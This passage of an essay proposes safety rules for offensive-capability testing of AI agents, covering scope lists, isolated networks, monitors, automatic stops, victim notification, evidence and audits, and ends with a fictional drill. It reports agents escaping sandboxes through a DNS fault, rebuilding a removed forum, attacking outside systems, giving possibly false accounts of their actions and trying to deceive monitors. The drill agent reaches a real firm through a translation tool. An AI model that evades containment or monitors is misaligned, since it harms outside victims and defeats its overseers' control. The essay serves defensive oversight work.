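| Bank tests (CBEST, DORA) | Control team and supervisor, usually in weekly reports | CBEST: findings without names | DORA: law; CBEST: supervisor's request |
| GridEx, Cyber Storm | Participants | General report, months later | Voluntary |

Organisers who attacked real systems on purpose nearly always had the owner's permission. The AI testers of 2026 planned to attack only simulated targets, so they had no owner to ask.

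Some rules from the older regimes are still easy to adopt. Someone must authorise the drill in writing, and someone who understands it must be reachable at any hour and able to stop it. It is much harder to agree on how strict the other rules should be, how fast people must act and who checks that they do.

### Scope and authority

The scope document for a European bank test is a good model because it lists what the testers will leave alone as well as what they will test, but human testers must use judgment where it has gaps. Some of AISI's agents targeted outsiders whose systems were on neither its permitted list nor its forbidden list.

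A standard could require testers to list what is forbidden, or to list what is permitted and forbid everything else. The second rule is better for agents, since a complete list of forbidden systems would have to include the rest of the internet. Under that rule, an agent may find a legitimate route that the designers overlooked and be unable to use it, but testers can review the blocked attempt afterwards and widen the scope for the next run.

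Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a research agent that may inspect a project's code but may not contact its maintainer. Both activities can take place on the same website, so the scope should list addresses and state for each one whether the agent may read, log in, write or attack.

It is less clear who should sign it. The testing firm should probably be responsible for starting a run, because it controls the machines and can check the network, but each company needs the right to stop a run without the other's consent. Someone who did not write the target list should also check every address on it for typos.

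### Network access

Locked Shields and DARPA's 2016 contest kept outsiders safe by building separate networks. Separation works less well with agents that look for a way out, as OpenAI's did. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a fault in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A tester who checks only web traffic could miss that route.

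The options for internet access, from most to least restricted, are a closed network, copied websites, a monitored gateway and open access. Open access has a real advantage mainly in tests of how well an AI system deceives people or researches an organisation.

A sensible rule would make closed networks the default and require a written reason for each outside site. It would also ban open access without live monitoring, which has now gone wrong both by accident and by design. It is still uncertain whether a gateway can contain the strongest agents for long. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sandboxes as one of several layers of protection, along with monitoring, blocking safeguards and work on the models' own conduct. Layering is prudent, but the layers can fail together if they all run on the same misconfigured system.

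### Monitoring

The weekly reports that attackers write in a bank test would be too slow for an agent, and an agent's own report may be false, so testers need continuous records that the agent cannot write or edit.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga gives similar advice to businesses that use agents. He would treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and check it against the logs of the system that received its commands. In a drill, the gateway and the simulated company's servers can keep such logs.

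Testers then have to choose what sets off an alarm. A connection to an unlisted address is the simplest trigger because nobody has to interpret it. Decoys are almost as good. CISA recommends placing realistic decoys near resources an intruder would want and says defenders can usually trust the resulting alerts, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. In a hacking test, though, the agent is supposed to steal passwords, so a decoy inside the range would set off constant alarms. It belongs just outside, for example on the machine that runs the harness.

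Neither trigger catches an agent that does something harmful through a series of permitted steps. It might open a project's page, copy the code and propose a bug fix, all of which programmers do every day. IBM's Gabe Goodhart suggests in the company's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* that developers train models to judge a whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. Monitors should do the same, which probably requires another AI model to read the transcripts. That would bring more false alarms, and the agent may try to deceive the monitor.

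### What an agent can do before anyone answers

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a minute, where an action is one command or web request. This rate is illustrative, and real agents may be much faster or slower. The number of actions taken before somebody responds is the rate multiplied by the delay in minutes and the number of agents.

| Delay | One agent | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 12,000 |
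| 18 minutes | 180 | 216,000 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 360,000 |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 720,000 |

About 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and the 60-minute row adds the 30 minutes it then gives them to rule out a false alarm. The 18-minute row comes from the September incident, in which Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The agent could still have been active during the review.

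When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The September result is better evidence because it came from a live incident.

The totals in the table measure an agent's opportunity to act and are a poor guide to damage. Hugging Face reconstructed only around 17,600 events for the whole attack, so most of 360,000 actions would probably never touch a victim, but a single correct password guess is enough to break in. A half-hour delay would have been short enough for that attack, but it could have been too long for Mythos 5's malicious package, which was online for only about an hour.

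Participants in NIST's workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The obvious solution is to let software stop the run.

### Stopping and restarting

In CBEST, the control group can halt a test whenever someone raises a concern. The person who has to make that decision for an AI agent may be asleep, and the agent may finish before anyone can reach them. Automatic stops solve this problem but have their own drawbacks.

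Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each hour of a run. Over a 40-hour run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. In a series of 500 such runs, the monitor would wrongly stop about 165.

The lost runs would also be a biased sample, because a monitor is most likely to react when the model does something unusual, and unusual methods may be the ones that succeed. If testers count the stopped runs as failures, they will underestimate the model. If they exclude those runs, the results may omit its most impressive attacks. Staff who have seen many false alarms will also be tempted to disable the monitor.

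NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring is designed to miss less, even if that means more false alarms. False alarms do little harm when a second reviewer checks them, but if each alarm ended a run, they would interrupt runs unnecessarily.

The best compromise is to match the response to how reliable the alarm is. Contact with an unlisted address, a touched decoy or a broken monitor should stop the run at once. A suspicious transcript should freeze the run until a person decides whether to resume it, and if nobody answers within a few minutes, the software should pause similar runs too. Freezing a virtual machine preserves its memory for investigators and allows the run to continue if the alarm was false.

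Stopping one machine may not be enough to stop an AI agent. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that an agent can have access to several tools and connected services. A proper stop therefore also cancels the agent's passwords and closes the gateway.

A drill can still yield a result after a run is stopped. In August, CISA published an account of its red team's attacks on two infrastructure organisations. According to *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026), one organisation caught and isolated the first intrusion, so the team continued from a position inside the network as if the intrusion had succeeded. Similarly, AI testers could stop a run when an agent leaves its scope, record that it did so, and continue a copy of the run on a closed network to see how far the agent would have got.

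The US agencies' advice to replay the incident against the repaired controls is the natural starting point for a restart rule, but it may not be enough. A podcast host quoted by IBM says that OpenAI researchers removed the agents' improvised forum and later found that the agents had built another. A standard could allow a restart after any repair, or it could also require testers to remove the agents' reason for leaving, for example by dropping an impossible task. The second rule takes longer, but OpenAI's experience in July supports it. Someone who is not waiting for the results should approve the restart.

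### Notice to victims, governments and other developers

Software companies already have a way to receive warnings from outsiders. In new guidance, CISA and four allied agencies advise them to publish a security contact in a standard file called security.txt, keep security reports out of customer support, and ideally reply within two or three business days. Two months earlier, CISA itself had failed to answer such a warning, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). A researcher who found its cloud keys in a public repository sent nine emails without a reply, and the agency learned of the leak when a reporter asked about it.

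A business day is a long time to wait if an agent has just copied a company's passwords. Small firms may have no security contact, and Anthropic still had not reached one of its three victims when it published. So a tester should use several channels at once, including the phone and the victim's hosting company, and keep trying until a person replies.

Companies have some good reasons to delay warning a victim. An early warning may contain errors, as OpenAI's first public statement did, or lead the victim to shut down healthy servers. Lawyers worry that it will read as an admission, and they may also want control of the investigation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to put investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protections.

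For victims, the case for speed is much stronger, partly because evidence disappears. According to TechRadar, logs are typically kept for 90 days. Services Australia waited 84 days, which under that limit would have left it less than a week to save its records from the day of the intrusion. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days.

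The tester can meet both concerns by sending the notice in stages. The first message, sent within hours, needs only the times, the addresses involved, what the agent appears to have done and a phone number. It should say which points are still uncertain. Explanations of motive and cause can follow weeks later, once the lawyers have reviewed them.

Contracts normally require a testing firm to tell a client about trouble in that client's own test, so notifying other developers requires a different trigger. A column in SC Media proposes that when a serious fault is found during one customer's test, the testing firm should notify every customer whose runs used the same configuration. Under such a clause, all of Irregular's customers would have heard about the open connection as soon as one of them found it. The column limits the duty to material defects in systems that the customer's runs used,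 which addresses a possible objection from testing firms that they would have to report every small bug.

Governments need reports they can compare. Eurasia Review calls for a common record of near-misses covering the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, how the operators contained the agent, and the effects. The developer, the tester and the cloud company may be in different countries, so a shared form would avoid a good deal of translation between legal systems. Whoever drafts the form should test it before adopting it. CISA tested a draft of its AI playbook in a tabletop exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

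### Evidence

A bank test's replay is useful because there is a second, independent record. AI drills often lack one and are hard to repeat, so if a log is missing, some questions may never be answered.

The SC Media column proposes that testers give the customer a configuration record, or "receipt", for every run. It would include the harness version, whether other customers shared the machines, and the location of the detailed evidence. The customer could later ask the testing firm to check all its past runs for a newly discovered fault. Smaller customers would benefit most, because they have less influence over a testing firm than a frontier developer does.

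It is harder to decide how long to keep the evidence. Bank testers must delete the passwords they obtain, and thieves would value a year of transcripts from hacking tests. But 90 days is too short, given how late Anthropic discovered its first break-in. One solution is to keep the receipts and network logs for at least a year, encrypt the stored transcripts, and destroy stolen passwords once the victim has replaced them and investigators have finished.

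### Independent checks

CISA's two red-team tests illustrate why an outsider should check a company's controls. One security centre stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. Because both had monitoring, they might have scored the same on a questionnaire.

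AI developers have no supervisor like a bank's to demand such a test, but the White House accord offers one option. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce how they will ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. If each company writes its own standard, audit results will not be comparable between companies.

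An industry body could write a common standard. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating such a body, according to anonymous sources cited in Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. In Demis Hassabis's version, the industry would pay for the body, the government would oversee it, and its staff would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies had no consensus, though he thought they knew far more about the subject than Congress.

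OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours legal requirements on developers and on the services that host and run their models. These would cover companies that stay out of a voluntary body, but they would take longer to introduce. For now, the safest arrangement is probably a short common checklist that an outside engineer applies to the actual test network before a series of runs starts. The engineer should try to get out of the network and then set off an alarm without warning, to see whether anyone stops the runs.

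### Public disclosure

A standard could call for anonymous findings like CBEST's or for named accounts like AISI's. Anonymity encourages firms to be frank, but it would be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers.

Under voluntary disclosure, AI companies have often revealed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, but estimates in TechRadar that the real number is over 80. He sells security services and the tally is his own, so the higher figure needs independent confirmation. Even a reliable count would be little help in judging risk without the total number of runs.

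Early publication can also do harm by revealing a flaw that nobody has repaired or identifying a victim that would prefer to stay anonymous, but neither risk justifies months of silence. Once a developer has warned the victim, it can publish a short notice that leaves out the victim's name and the method of attack, then add the details after the repair. Competitors could then search their own logs for the same fault.

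### An invented drill, from plan to report

The following drill and all its numbers are fictional. A developer hires a testing firm to measure how often a new model can steal a marked file from a simulated freight company. Some of the work requires current software, so the agents get a gateway to three real websites. The two companies agree on these rules of engagement.

| Clause | Rule for this drill |
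|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure ability in 500 runs, 50 at a time, of up to 40 hours each |
| Authority | Senior staff at both companies sign; the cloud company agrees in writing |
| Targets | 60 machines at listed private addresses, with names ending in ".test" |
| Forbidden actions | Contacting people, opening accounts, publishing anything, spending money, attacking any other system |
| Instructions | The prompt lists the targets and forbidden actions and warns that the gateway leads to real websites; the harness repeats this whenever it condenses the record |
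| Network | Downloads only, from a package registry, a code-sharing site and a site with software manuals |
| Model's safeguards | Cyber classifiers off |
| Dead ends | After 500 steps without progress, the harness supplies the next password; testers score later steps separately |
| Monitoring | Gateway and target machines keep their own logs; a model from another developer reviews them every ten minutes |
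| Automatic stop | An unlisted connection, a touched decoy or a broken monitor ends the run |
| Pause | A reviewer's warning freezes the run; if nobody answers within ten minutes, the other runs freeze too |
| Human stop | The person on call at either company can stop everything without giving a reason |
| Restart | Someone outside the test team approves it after a replay |
| Notice | Victim within four hours of confirmation; US agencies and affected customers within 24 hours |
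| Evidence | Receipts and logs kept for a year; stolen data encrypted |
| Independent check | An outside engineer tests the network beforehand and triggers one unannounced alarm |
| Publication | Short notice within seven days after the victim has heard; full report within 60 days |

The outside engineer finds and closes one leak before the start, and the first 300 runs finish without an incident. In run 312, the agent gets stuck and searches the site with software manuals, which has a translation tool that fetches any web address a reader enters. At 02:10 the agent uses the tool to open the parcel-tracking page of a real freight firm, which it mistakes for a partner of its target. By changing a number in the address, it retrieves the delivery records of 11 customers. The gateway logs these requests only as downloads from a permitted site and lets them through.

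At 02:16 the reviewing model detects the second address inside the requests and freezes the run. At the illustrative rate of 10 actions a minute, the agent could have taken about 60 actions by then. A 30-minute delay would have allowed 300, enough to copy many more records.

The engineer on call confirms at 02:21 that the freight firm is real, freezes the other 49 runs and closes the gateway. At 04:00 the testing firm emails the freight firm's security contact with the times, the addresses and an estimate of nine records. Nobody replies, so the testing firm phones when the office opens at eight. By noon it has corrected the estimate to 11. It offers to pay for help but does not access the freight firm's website again.

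The same morning, the testing firm searches the logs of earlier runs for uses of the translation tool. Two agents had used it to read public news pages. The team records these runs as near-misses because the agents had left the permitted sites without causing harm, and reports them to the agencies with the incident. Two other customers have used the same gateway, and both get a notice.

The testing firm replaces the manuals site with a copy on its own server. The outside engineer replays the agent's requests, which now fail, and looks for similar tools on the other two sites. One of the developer's senior managers, who has no part in the test, approves the restart on the third day. The 49 frozen runs restart from the beginning, followed by the remaining 150.

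The final report keeps the results from the two networks apart:

| | Original gateway | Repaired gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Runs scored | 294 | 196 |
| File stolen | 171 (58%) | 106 (54%) |
| Runs lost to false alarms | 6 | 3 |
| Runs that reached a real firm | 1 | 0 |

The difference in success could easily be chance, so the repair seems to have had little effect on the test. The incident rate should be based on the 350 runs that used the original gateway, including the 49 that the engineer interrupted, rather than all 500, because the later runs had no access to the translation tool. One incident in 350 runs gives a 95% range from about one in 2,000 to one in 60 (Wilson interval). If the developer planned another 10,000 runs with a similar hidden gap in the gateway, it should expect between about five and 160 real firms to receive the same phone call.
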